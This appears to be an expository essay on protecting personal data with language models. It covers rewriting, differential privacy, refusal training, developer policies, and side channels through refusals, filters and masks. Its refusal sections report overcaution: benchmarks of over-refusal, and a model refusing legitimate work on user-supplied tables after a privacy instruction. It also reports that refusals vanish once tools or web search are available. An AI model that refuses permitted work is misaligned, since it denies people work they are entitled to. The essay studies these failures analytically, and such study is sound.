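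In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether software that detects personal data finds surrogates as often as the real values they replace. They work at Custodian Labs, which makes the surrogate tool they tested. Across seven datasets, 11 detectors found 75.9% of the original values and 74.7% of the surrogates, so the surrogates looked nearly as genuine to the software as the originals. However, the tool replaced only 52% of the identifiers in one of the two medical datasets and 78% in the other, and Bao and colleagues say it shouldn't be relied on alone.

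### Surrogates that only the model sees

An operator can also put surrogates in the prompt and swap the real values back into the answer, as some gateways do with placeholders. *SurrogateShield* tests such a tool. Prompts with surrogates scored 94.85% on a measure of similarity in meaning to the originals, while prompts with placeholders scored 81.59%. The test compared only prompts, so it doesn't show how much better the answers were.

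The researchers also asked a Claude model to recover 196 hidden values. It recovered three from the prompts with placeholders and none from those with surrogates. They argue that a stronger model would do no better, because a random surrogate has no connection to the original. That is true of the surrogate itself, but the rest of the prompt can still reveal the original. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 recognised no celebrities from short descriptions with surrogates. After the experimenters reworded the prompt, it recognised the celebrities in 69% of the descriptions.

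### Rewriting until the guesses fail

To hide facts that the surrounding words reveal, software has to know what a reader could infer from them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, use a language model to find out. Their method repeats these steps:

1. A guessing model reads the text and infers personal attributes, such as the writer's age or home town, with its reasons.
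2. A rewriting model receives the guesses and changes the words that led to them, by removing details or making them vaguer.
3. The guessing model tries again on the new text, without seeing earlier versions.
4. The loop stops when the guessing model can infer nothing more or after a fixed number of rounds.

Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment whose writer was 9 when the first iPhone came out and is now 25. A detector that masks only one of the two ages has a recall of about 50%, but anyone can still work out the writer's age from the other. The researchers therefore measure protection by how often a model correctly guesses personal details from the finished text.

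In a test on 426 profiles of real Reddit comments, GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7% of the attributes from the original text and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool masked it. After three rounds of the rewriting loop, with GPT-4 in both roles, it guessed 45.3%, and after five rounds, 41.6%.

The guesses make rewriting much more effective. Without them, five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 protected people less than two rounds of the full loop. Plain paraphrasing by another model changed the text a lot but barely reduced the guesses, because a paraphrase of Marta's sentence still mentions insulin.

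The rewriting loop works best on precise details. Three rounds cut correct guesses of a writer's city to 1.3%, compared with 24.6% after masking. Correct guesses of the country remained at 46.1%, compared with 59.2% after masking. Some of the remaining guesses rely on stereotypes. Even after the rewriter has removed every mention of the writer's sex, a model may guess that someone writing about lipstick is a woman, and it will often be right.

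Fifty participants also rated the rewritten text higher than the masked text. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, readability averaged 0.89 for rewriting and 0.38 for masking, and preservation of meaning averaged 0.73 and 0.47, respectively. The meaning score for rewriting fell with repetition, from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

These were informal comments, where a row of masks looks strange. Staab and colleagues accept that masking may suit court documents and patient records, where keeping the original wording matters more. They also warn that text that protects against GPT-4 might not protect against a more capable model or someone with background knowledge. GPT-4 is now old, and current agents can search the web for the people they are trying to identify.

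The loop also exposes the original text to another company if the rewriting model runs on that company's servers. Operators can avoid this by running a model themselves, and Staab and colleagues found that such models also beat the commercial masking tool. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) reports that the loop can ruin a text's usefulness when the local model is small. *GRASP* (2026) tries to fix this by training one model to guess personal details, rewrite the text and judge how much of its meaning survives.

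### What differential privacy promises a sentence

The loop shows only that a particular model failed to guess. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee against any reader, however capable. *DP-Rewrite* (2022) sets out the version for single texts, known as local differential privacy. For any two input texts x and x′ and any output y, the rewriting system must satisfy:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

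Here P is a probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the operator chooses. A small ε means that every input is almost equally likely to produce any given output, so the output reveals little about which text went in.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Marta wrote "insulin" or "an inhaler" in an otherwise identical sentence. With ε = 1, seeing the output can raise the reader's confidence in the right one to at most e/(e + 1), or about 73%. With ε = 10, the limit is about 99.995%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. The ε values add up when a system changes words one at a time, so 20 words at ε = 10 each give a total of 200.

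A strict guarantee must cover any two texts, however different. *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that this is because any two inputs count as neighbours. Suppose a system with ε = 1 turns Marta's complaint into a complaint about a late fridge 90% of the time and into something else 10% of the time. It can then turn a pancake recipe into something else at most 27% of the time, so it must turn the recipe into a complaint about a late fridge at least 73% of the time.

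No useful rewriter makes every pair of texts hard to tell apart, so a system must either lose the meaning or use a large ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee. *DP-BART* suggests a more limited guarantee, for example one that only requires texts within the same dataset to be hard to tell apart. Marta's complaint could then still read as a complaint after rewriting, but a reader would learn that the original was a complaint.

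The rewriting system ADePT compresses a text into a list of numbers, adds random noise to them and generates new text from the result. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested ADePT and other systems at ε values from 250 to 2,500. Even at 250, the two probabilities can differ by a factor with 109 digits, so the formula provides no practical guarantee at these values.

In practice, the systems behaved very differently from what their ε values suggested. Direct measurement showed that the output of ADePT and DP-BART revealed almost nothing, even at ε values as high as 1,000 or 2,500, but both systems badly damaged the text's usefulness. Systems that replaced one token at a time had smaller ε values, but they kept the text more useful and protected private attributes less. An operator therefore can't choose between two such products by comparing their ε values.

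The noise also affects how the text reads. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025) found that these systems have particular trouble with longer texts. It also found that a related method without noise produced more readable and coherent text, though that method gives up the differential privacy guarantee. *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) found that the noise systematically changes a text's style, in ways that go beyond replacing individual words.

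*DP-IPI* (2026) reduces the loss of usefulness by rewriting only the indirect identifiers that a detector finds in clinical notes. The rewritten notes were about as useful for medical predictions as the originals. But an identifier that the detector misses stays exposed, as with masking.

### How much do eleven models remove?

*RedacBench* compares masking with the guess-and-rewrite method on the same texts. Its 514 texts are student essays, company emails and government emails, and it has 187 policies on what must stay confidential. The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 facts, including some that a reader must infer, and marked which facts each policy covers.

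A model receives a text and its policies and produces a redacted version. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judges which facts a reader could still infer. The security score is the share of sensitive facts removed, and the utility score is the share of other facts preserved.

For example, a policy might protect customers' names and health. Marta's sentence then has two sensitive facts, her name and her insulin, and four others: she bought a mini-fridge, the brand was Florence, it came late and the delay was four days. Masking only her name removes one sensitive fact and keeps all four others, for a security score of 50% and a utility score of 100%. The one-round rewrite in the first table removes both sensitive facts but loses the brand and the exact delay, for a security score of 100% and a utility score of 50%.

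The results for the eleven models follow the same pattern. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Sensitive facts removed: average (range) | Other facts preserved: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 41% (36–52%) | 79% (73–85%) |
| Rewriting, one round | 59% (47–72%) | 63% (49–75%) |
| Rewriting, two rounds | 67% (57–81%) | 54% (38–65%) |

With masking, the choice of model made little difference. Ten of the eleven models removed between 36% and 45% of the sensitive facts, and GPT-5 did no better than much smaller models. The models differed more when rewriting. After two rounds, GPT-5-mini had removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts, more than any other model, but preserved only 37.6% of the other facts.

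An email praising an employee called Patti Sullivan shows how rewriting can make text less useful. The original mentions that she often came in before 4 AM, that she covered for a named colleague and that a pipeline explosion made her work critical. After one round of rewriting, she is "the employee", who showed dedication during "operational challenges". The names of the sender and recipient disappear only in the second round. By then the email no longer contains the facts that would justify giving her an award.

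Rewriting can preserve more than this. When the researchers redacted the texts by hand, one version removed 62.8% of the sensitive facts and preserved 85.2% of the other facts. Claude Sonnet 4, which had one of the best balances between removing and preserving facts, removed 59.5% and preserved 68.6% after one round. The tested models date from 2025, so newer ones may be closer to the human result.

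How much better rewriting performs than masking depends heavily on the judge. On texts redacted by GPT-4.1, masking was scored as removing 36.4% of the sensitive facts by another judge and 86.6% by GPT-5. Two rounds of rewriting scored 77.0% and 96.6%, so the gap shrank from 41 points to 10. Every judge ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Many of the facts are business secrets, so the scores are an imperfect measure of personal privacy.

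Rewriting also works less well on text that arrives in pieces, such as a chatbot's answer. When GPT-4.1-nano had to redact each piece before seeing the next, its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because later sentences sometimes revealed why an earlier one was sensitive.

### When the new text is false

The main objection to rewriting is that it can put false statements in a document. Unlike a black bar, "Karin Holm has asthma" looks like an ordinary fact, and a clerk might act on it. If the invented name, number or address belongs to a real person, the rewritten document also attributes Marta's complaint to someone who never made it.

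This can happen even when the software changes very little. For questions such as which pharmacies are nearby, *SurrogateShield* changes the house number by two to eight so that the answer stays useful, but the new number may be a neighbour's.

False details can also spoil later analysis. Bao and colleagues found that replacing ages with random ones lowered the accuracy of sorting patients into age groups by 14 to 23 points, while masking lowered it by 5 to 7. The commercial tool, which chose its surrogates more carefully, changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. None of the methods changed the accuracy of classifying diagnoses by more than one point, so false ages may go unnoticed until an analysis depends on age.

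Some methods deliberately produce false information. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), for example, cites work that protects people by randomising a private attribute. The false information may mislead a stalker but will also mislead a doctor or clerk. Inaccurate statements about an identifiable person can conflict with the GDPR's accuracy principle.

Restoring the real values before anyone reads the answer avoids most of this. *SurrogateShield* reports no failures in 1,124 test queries. But if restoration does fail, a reader will notice a leftover placeholder like [PERSON_1] but may mistake a leftover fake name like "Karin Holm" for the real one. Restoration also won't correct advice that the model based on a false value, such as an invented age for a patient.

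Labelling is the simplest remedy. Osborne and colleagues put a notice at the top of each file stating that synthetic text has replaced the identifying information. That works for researchers who use the whole file, but the notice is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. A clerk also can't tell from the notice which details are false. Marking each surrogate would make that clear, but readers could then spot any real name that was missed, because it would be unmarked.

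Obviously fictional values have the same problem. Nobody will mistake "Customer Bluebell" for a real customer, but if the rewrite misses a "Marta" in the same text, readers can tell that name is real. The approach is also hard to extend beyond names. An age has to be implausible, such as 212, to look fictional, and an implausible age may break the software that reads it.

A better remedy is to make the text vaguer without inventing anything. *RedacBench* instructs models to generalise and add no new facts. GPT-4.1 mostly did this, but 3.36% of the facts in its rewrites had no support in the originals. *RedacBench* gives changing "Patti" to "Alice" as an example of this error. Vague text can also mislead even when it is true. A manager who reads that Patti showed dedication has no reason to suspect that the original described two months of seven-day work weeks.

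The shop could show the clerk a version that combines vaguer wording with visible marks: "A customer says a small fridge [needed for a medical reason] came four days late." The clerk can see that someone has changed the text and that the delay was serious, and nothing in the sentence is false. The shop would still have to check the model's wording against the original, and the exact delay could still help a colleague find Marta's order.

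## How reliably do models refuse requests for personal data?

Models refuse requests for personal data inconsistently. In one 2026 test, four of five chatbots withheld a reporter's phone number and the fifth gave out an old one. In another, several models that usually refused to profile a stranger complied once they could search the web. Models also refuse harmless requests, and the same training causes both this mistake and the failure to refuse harmful ones.

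### How a model learns to refuse

Training a model only to predict text does not teach it to withhold phone numbers, so developers add that behaviour in later training. They first train the model on example requests with good answers, some of which are refusals, to make those answers more probable. The model then writes several answers to each new request, and a grader, often another model that applies the developer's rules, scores them. Further training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

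Developers can also use written rules more directly in training. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, trains a model to recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering.

The grader's penalties strongly affect how often the model refuses. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and revealing something private loses 10. If the chance that a request is inappropriate is p, answering it earns (1 − p) − 10p points on average. This is negative when p is above 1/11, or about 9%, so the model scores best by refusing many requests that are probably harmless. If the penalty were 2 points, refusing would score better only when p is above a third.

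### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rules for its models, prohibits models from giving out people's private or sensitive details, even when these are already on the web (October 2025 version). Neither users nor operators can switch this rule off. What counts as private depends partly on the context.

OpenAI illustrates the rules with examples:

| Request | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
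|---|---|
| The phone number and email address of Toronto's mayor | Give the office's contact details |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Refuse, and offer the office's details |
| A list of estate agents in Plano, Texas | Give names and contact details |
| Home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of a company's employees | Refuse those details, and suggest another way to approach the company |
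| A spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers from an alumni directory the user has uploaded | Make the spreadsheet |

In every example except the mobile number, OpenAI also lists a flat refusal as a violation.

The alumni directory falls under an exception for content the user supplies. OpenAI reasons that users already have this content, so translating or reformatting it adds little risk. The model should assume that the user has the right to share it, but must not add missing details. The exception would cover the shop's clerk who pastes in Marta's complaint and asks for a summary. It helps less if the assistant fetches the complaint from a ticket system, because it covers only what the user includes directly. The model then has to judge from context whether a clerk should read about Marta's illness.

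OpenAI has since revised these rules more than once. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the version published on October 29, 2026, which is reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. One difference is that OpenAI now stresses "exposing private personal information" when it describes the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. Mowshowitz dislikes this change because the old description put more emphasis on preventing physical harm.

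The new version also covers what a model remembers about its user. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI now asks for contextual integrity by name. For example, if a user once told the model that she is pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. Few people would dispute that, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a draft asking her manager for less travel, since mentioning the pregnancy might help her.

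Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version of January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the response that would work best for the whole group. People asking for a stranger's home address would include old friends and delivery drivers, but also stalkers. A firmer rule bars operators from using Claude for clearly illegal privacy violations against its users. Because that rule covers only users, protection for someone like Marta's neighbour depends on how Claude weighs the values.

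Google's December 2024 Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids using its models to track or monitor people without their consent, or to use personal data without legally required consent. These rules clearly rule out building a secret profile of an ex-partner, but because they apply to users, they don't settle whether Gemini should give out someone's phone number when asked.

OpenAI takes a stricter position on data already online than many people do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, asked 60 people whether investigating someone's public information invades that person's privacy. Answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". They rated a profile compiled from many sources as a worse intrusion than the individual facts, so a rule applied to one fact at a time will miss what bothers them most.

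All these documents describe how developers want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its deployed models did not yet fully follow it, and Cornelißen quotes the same admission from the 2026 version. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe published a set of tests that measures how closely OpenAI's models follow the *Model Spec*.

### A reporter asks for his own number

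The journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number and tried to persuade some of those that refused. Grok still refused when he said it was a matter of life and death, as did Claude when he claimed that Matt Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it.

Only Grok recognised that Novak was asking about himself. That doesn't help much, because a chatbot usually can't check that users are who they say they are, and a stalker could make the same claim. The refusals did Novak little harm, since he knows his own number. They are a bigger problem for people who want to find out what a chatbot would tell others about them, because the chatbot could refuse them but disclose the data to someone who words the request differently.

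The chatbots that refused also differed in what they withheld. Perplexity withheld Novak's phone number and masked his email address, but gave out his username on the messaging app Signal, which is another way to contact him. Gemini suggested two email addresses that he had published himself. When Novak gave it a phone number and asked whose it was, Gemini named him, while the other chatbots declined. He hands that number out freely, so the answer did no harm, but a model that does reverse lookups could also identify someone who wants their number to stay anonymous.

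These results come from one reporter using one set of prompts, and a chatbot may answer differently the next time. They do show that the chatbots differed in what they treated as private about the same man.

### Refusals that disappear with web search

*Profiling for Pennies* tested refusal more systematically. Chen and colleagues obtained consent from 30 first authors from a computer science conference, then asked various models to build a profile of each person from their name and main affiliation. The researchers didn't tell the models that the people had consented.

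| Model | Refused, without search | Refused, with search | Facts correct, without search | Facts correct, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

A fact counted as correct only if it was true and clearly about the right person. Without search, the models could reveal almost nothing true about these people and their answers were mostly errors, so the refusals protected very little. With search, GPT-4o could find accurate information and never refused.

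Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests for personal data without search, and none when it could search and reason before answering. Its deep research mode, which runs long investigations on its own, refused every request. But a research agent that Chen and colleagues built on the same model refused only 3%. The agent found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, while human experts found 15.

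A refusal rate of 0% isn't necessarily a failure, because any answer counted as a non-refusal, including one that listed only publications and a university web page. Researchers publish such details so that others can find them. Some of the refusals without search may also have occurred because the model had no information about the person. Still, with access to search, the models stopped refusing even requests to profile a named person, and showed no sign of treating these requests as sensitive.

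The loss of refusals may have a more general cause. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models many kinds of harmful requests, not specifically about personal data.

In ordinary conversation, the models refused between 73% and almost 100% of requests for personal data. The researchers then gave the models tools, first telling them to keep answering in words and later telling them to act.

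| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |

Refusals fell in all eight models as soon as tools were visible. The models' internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as much more harmful before the model refused it. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the results of safety tests done in conversation may not carry over to agents. An operator who adds web search or a customer database to an assistant should therefore retest its refusals with those tools connected.

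### Refusing harmless requests

XSTest, an early test of over-refusal published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Some ask for public information about public figures, and others ask for private details about fictional characters, who have no privacy to protect. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. GPT-4 answered nearly all of them, but its main weakness was questions about the privacy of fictional characters, apparently because it had learned to treat requests for someone's address as suspicious whether or not the person was real.

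OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has a much larger set of harmless prompts, with privacy as one of ten categories. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This is consistent with the grader's penalties, since a heavier penalty for leaks makes the model more cautious about everything that resembles a leak.

In a newer experiment by Ko and colleagues, a privacy instruction led Claude 4.5 to refuse legitimate work on two tables that the user had provided for the task. A shop that adds "protect customers' privacy" to its assistant's instructions could get the same refusal that Marta's clerk received, even though the clerk already has the complaint open.

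Even a low rate of over-refusal can mean that most refusals are wrong, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose 1 request in 100 is inappropriate, and a model refuses 95% of inappropriate requests and 5% of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it correctly refuses 95 and wrongly refuses 495, so about 84% of its refusals are wrong. Users who learn this will reasonably start looking for ways around the refusals.

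### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Its reply broke off and an error message appeared. This suggests that separate software blocked the name, since a model that refuses normally finishes its sentence.

Reporters found several other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley, a law professor, of sexual harassment. Blocking their names would have kept ChatGPT from repeating the false stories, but also from saying anything true about either man.

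The reason ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer" was less clear. Many users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, had asked for its removal, but he told the *Guardian* that he hadn't. OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". ChatGPT could write the name again within days, but other names still stopped its responses after the fix.

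Blocking a name affects everyone who has it. During those days, a job applicant called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to write his covering letter, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could have lost a set of reports. The name had caused similar trouble before, when a theatre historian in Manchester called David Mayer had problems with his post and travel because a wanted Chechen militant had used it as an alias.

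A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears with a particular false claim, such as Hood's name with a prison sentence for bribery. Other Brian Hoods could then use the chatbot normally. But the filter would have to recognise the claim in any wording and still allow a news report that ChatGPT had once made it. A filter that blocks the name alone is far easier to build, which probably explains its appeal to a company facing legal action.

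### Do people prefer a partial answer?

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. Its 480 participants each judged eight pairs of requests and responses, 3,840 in total. The requests covered potential harms in general, not just personal data, and the researchers varied the user's motive and how the model responded.

The model's response affected participants' perceptions far more than the user's motive did. Participants liked partial compliance best, where the model gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on. It cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Yet the nine models in the study rarely answered this way unprompted, and six reward models, which developers use as graders in training, undervalued such answers. Training with those graders would therefore make a model less likely to give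 the answers participants preferred.

These ratings come from people in the user's position. Marta isn't the user, and a summary that pleases the clerk may still reveal more about her than she would like. So the study supports using partial answers to make refusals less annoying, but it can't show how much a partial answer should contain.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method it used for GPT-5. Earlier training had mainly taught models to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. In safe completions, a grader scores the answer itself. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for more serious violations, and scores the rest for helpfulness. A refusal that offers a useful alternative can also earn credit.

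The request for company employees' details shows the difference. The scores below are invented, and multiplying them is a simple way to combine safety with helpfulness.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists everything, including home addresses | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Leaves out private details and explains how to contact the company's partnerships team | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

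Under these scores, a flat refusal is almost as bad as a leak, and the model learns to look for the third answer.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its predecessor o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. The announcement grouped results by the user's apparent intent and illustrated the training method, safe completions, with a question about igniting fireworks, so it gives little indication of how the method performs on personal data. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a score for personal data, but that score reflects all of the model's training and doesn't show how much safe completions contributed.

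Partial answers are also probably less useful for personal data than for fireworks. An explanation of chemistry usually becomes less dangerous as it becomes more general, but even part of a phone number or address can do harm. The last four digits of a phone number may be enough to pick a customer out of a list, and naming the town instead of the street could still help a violent ex-partner. Partial answers work well when a request has separable parts, as with the company's employees, or a safe substitute, such as the mayor's office number. If someone asks only for Marta's home address and has no good reason to know it, the model can't offer anything useful, except perhaps to pass on a message.

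## Can a refusal or a mask itself reveal something?

A refusal reveals something whenever the system is more likely to refuse for one answer than for another. Suppose an employer asks a clinic's assistant whether a job applicant has epilepsy, and 1% of applicants have it. The assistant refuses 90% of the time when the applicant has epilepsy and 5% of the time when they don't.

Out of 10,000 applicants, 100 have epilepsy, and the assistant refuses to answer about 90 of them. It also refuses for 495 of the other 9,900. So 90 of the 585 refusals, or about 15%, concern someone with epilepsy. The assistant has disclosed no record, but its refusal has raised the probability that an applicant has epilepsy from 1% to about 15%.

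The effect is larger for an employer who already suspects epilepsy. A refusal is 18 times as likely when the applicant has epilepsy (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of epilepsy by 18. If the employer had put the probability at 30%, a refusal would raise it to about 89%.

If the assistant refused equally often in both cases, a refusal would leave the probability at 1%. Refusing everyone 5% of the time would equalise the rates, but the assistant would then answer the other 95% of questions, which is worse. The safe way is to refuse every question of this kind, which means 10,000 refusals instead of 585.

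This leak occurs when a system refuses the same question more often if the answer is "yes". Refusing some kinds of question more often than others doesn't by itself cause the leak, because people already know which kind of detail they asked for. For example, the commercial agents that Jarin and colleagues tested refused requests for identifiers far more often than requests for preferences.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a refusal. When ChatGPT refused to write the name "David Mayer", many users suspected, apparently wrongly, that a member of the Rothschild family had arranged for its removal.

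### When a database should deny a question

Database researchers studied this problem long before chatbots. In query auditing, a database answers questions about groups of people, such as totals and maximums, and software called an auditor denies any question whose answer would expose one person's value. Kenthapadi's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, showed that the denials themselves leak information. Some earlier auditors leaked enough for an attacker to expose a large fraction of the people in the data.

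Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, retold here with sick days. A manager asks how many sick days three employees took in total, and the answer is 15. The manager then asks for the largest number any of them took, and the auditor refuses to answer.

The largest number can't be below 5, because the three employees took 15 days in total. If it were above 5, the auditor would have given it, because the answer wouldn't show which employee took that many days. The auditor would refuse only if it were exactly 5, because then all three took 5 days. The manager can therefore work out everyone's sick leave from the denial.

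Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a solution called simulatable auditing in 2005. The auditor decides whether to answer a new question using only that question, the earlier questions and the answers it gave, without using the unreleased data. The person asking has the same information and could have predicted the decision, so they learn nothing new from a denial.

| Days taken | Auditor that looks at the data | Simulatable auditor |
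|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Denies, which reveals all three values | Denies |
| 4, 5, 6 | Answers 6 | Denies |
| 2, 4, 9 | Answers 9 | Denies |

The table also shows that after giving out the total, the simulatable auditor has to refuse to answer the second question every time, because 5, 5, 5 is always possible. The manager therefore loses a statistic that would nearly always have been harmless.

Kenthapadi also developed a version based on probabilities, which measures how much an answer would change someone's beliefs about a value. This is closer to how people are harmed in practice, because an employer who only suspects that an applicant has epilepsy can still reject the application.

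*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead has the auditor work out what each denial reveals and take that into account in later decisions. This is manageable for sums and maximums but would be much harder for a chatbot, because nobody can list everything a refusal in ordinary language might suggest.

### Refusing before reading the record

An operator can still apply the main idea of simulatable auditing to a language model by having the system decide whether to answer based on the question and the user's role, before it opens the record. The shop could have a rule that complaint clerks never see customers' illnesses. If a clerk asks about Marta's health, the assistant replies "I can't discuss customers' health," as it would for any other customer.

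The refusal that Marta's clerk received at the start breaks this rule. The clerk read that the complaint "contains private details about a customer's health and another person's address", and now knows that Marta has some health problem and that somebody else is involved. An error message that names the type of data a filter has found also breaks the rule.

The reason an assistant gives for refusing can also reveal something. Jarin and colleagues found that Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its responses and Replika in 2.5%. If an assistant says "I can't share that" when it has the data and "I don't know" when it doesn't, the user can tell whether it has the data, so the wording has to be the same in both cases.

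A refusal can itself contain the personal data. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that 27 of the 52 answers that leaked a protected value were refusals that quoted it.

Even when a refusal is carefully worded, a model that has read a secret may hint at it elsewhere. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared in any story, but the themes often revealed it. One model, told to hide the word "patience", wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Models with 12 billion or more parameters leaked the word this way, but the 3 billion and 8 billion parameter models did not, so more capable models may be worse at hiding secrets.

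*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless answers carry some information about it. The researchers recovered full social security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a case closer to a diagnosis in a customer's file than a secret word in a story is. They needed a model trained for the purpose, so a clerk is unlikely to recover personal data this way by accident.

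The most dependable remedy is to keep the data away from the model when the task doesn't need it. Lee and Lee compared two ways of protecting named fields in trade documents. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when the prompt merely told the model about its duties, and in none when software removed the fields first. But protected values outside the named fields still reached the model in all seven cases tested. The shop would have the same problem, because Marta described her illness in the text of her message, not in a field marked "health".

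### Filters that show what was in the training data

An exact-match filter, which blocks copies of training text, has to depend on what is in the training data, so it can't follow the rule for simulatable auditing. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that if a system never outputs training text, any passage it does output wasn't in the training data, and if it fails to output a passage it would otherwise have produced, that passage probably was.

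The researchers tested this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that had such a filter. They estimated from the code the filter blocked that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021. That was harmless, since the code was already public.

In a second, more serious test, the researchers set up a filter on an open model and added 1,000 private keys, which work like very long passwords, to the filter's list. The model had never been trained on these keys, so it couldn't have memorized them. The researchers still recovered about 90% of the keys from the way the filter behaved. This took about 340,000 queries on average, so a limit on queries would make it much harder.

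A mathematical privacy guarantee on the model doesn't help, because it doesn't cover the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a single training example can decide whether the filter blocks an answer, however carefully the developer trained the model.

How much this matters depends on what people can learn about someone from their presence in the data. A block on a famous speech shows only that the developer used the speech. If the shop trained a model on old complaints and blocked copies of them, a block could show that Marta had complained. Similarly, if a chatbot will write any phone number except Fernando's, people can guess that he objected.

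A rejection can also reveal what other users have sent, because some security filters reject a request that closely resembles one from another user. In a test with 2,000 images, half of which the system had already received, researchers identified exactly which half from the filter's rejections. Keeping a separate history for each user prevents this, but then an attacker can avoid the filter by using several accounts.

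These leaks are a reason to be careful about what goes on a filter's list, but they don't justify removing the filter from a model that recites personal data to anyone who asks, because exploiting the filter takes more effort than reading a phone number the model has recited.

### Clues in the placeholders

Masks, like refusals, can reveal information. Placeholders hide values, but their type, number, length and position all narrow down what those values could be. The examples below are invented.

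| Clue | Masked text | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Type | She has [ILLNESS]. | She is ill |
| Number | [PERSON_1] lives with [PERSON_2] and [PERSON_3]. | Three people live there |
| Length | She saw Dr ** on Monday. (The clinic's doctors are Ng, Okafor and Lindholm.) | She saw Dr Ng |
| Position | She injects [MEDICATION] before meals. | The drug is probably insulin |

A placeholder's type label matters most when the software masks only some of the possible values. Suppose a clinic's software masks positive HIV results and leaves negative ones readable. Then "HIV test: [RESULT]" means the test was positive. If the software masks the result on every form, including forms where the patient never had the test, the placeholder reveals nothing. In the same way, a refusal reveals nothing if it is equally likely whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

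The length of a mask is the easiest clue to remove, because every mask can have the same width whatever it covers. Hiding the number of people is harder, because replacing both [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2] with the same mask can make a dispute between them impossible to follow.

A vaguer label such as [PRIVATE] hides the type of information removed, but it also makes the text less useful. In *The Text Beside the Image*, a model classified sections of medical records better with typed placeholders than with surrogates. The labels probably helped because they showed what kind of information each section contained, and a curious colleague can learn the same thing from them.

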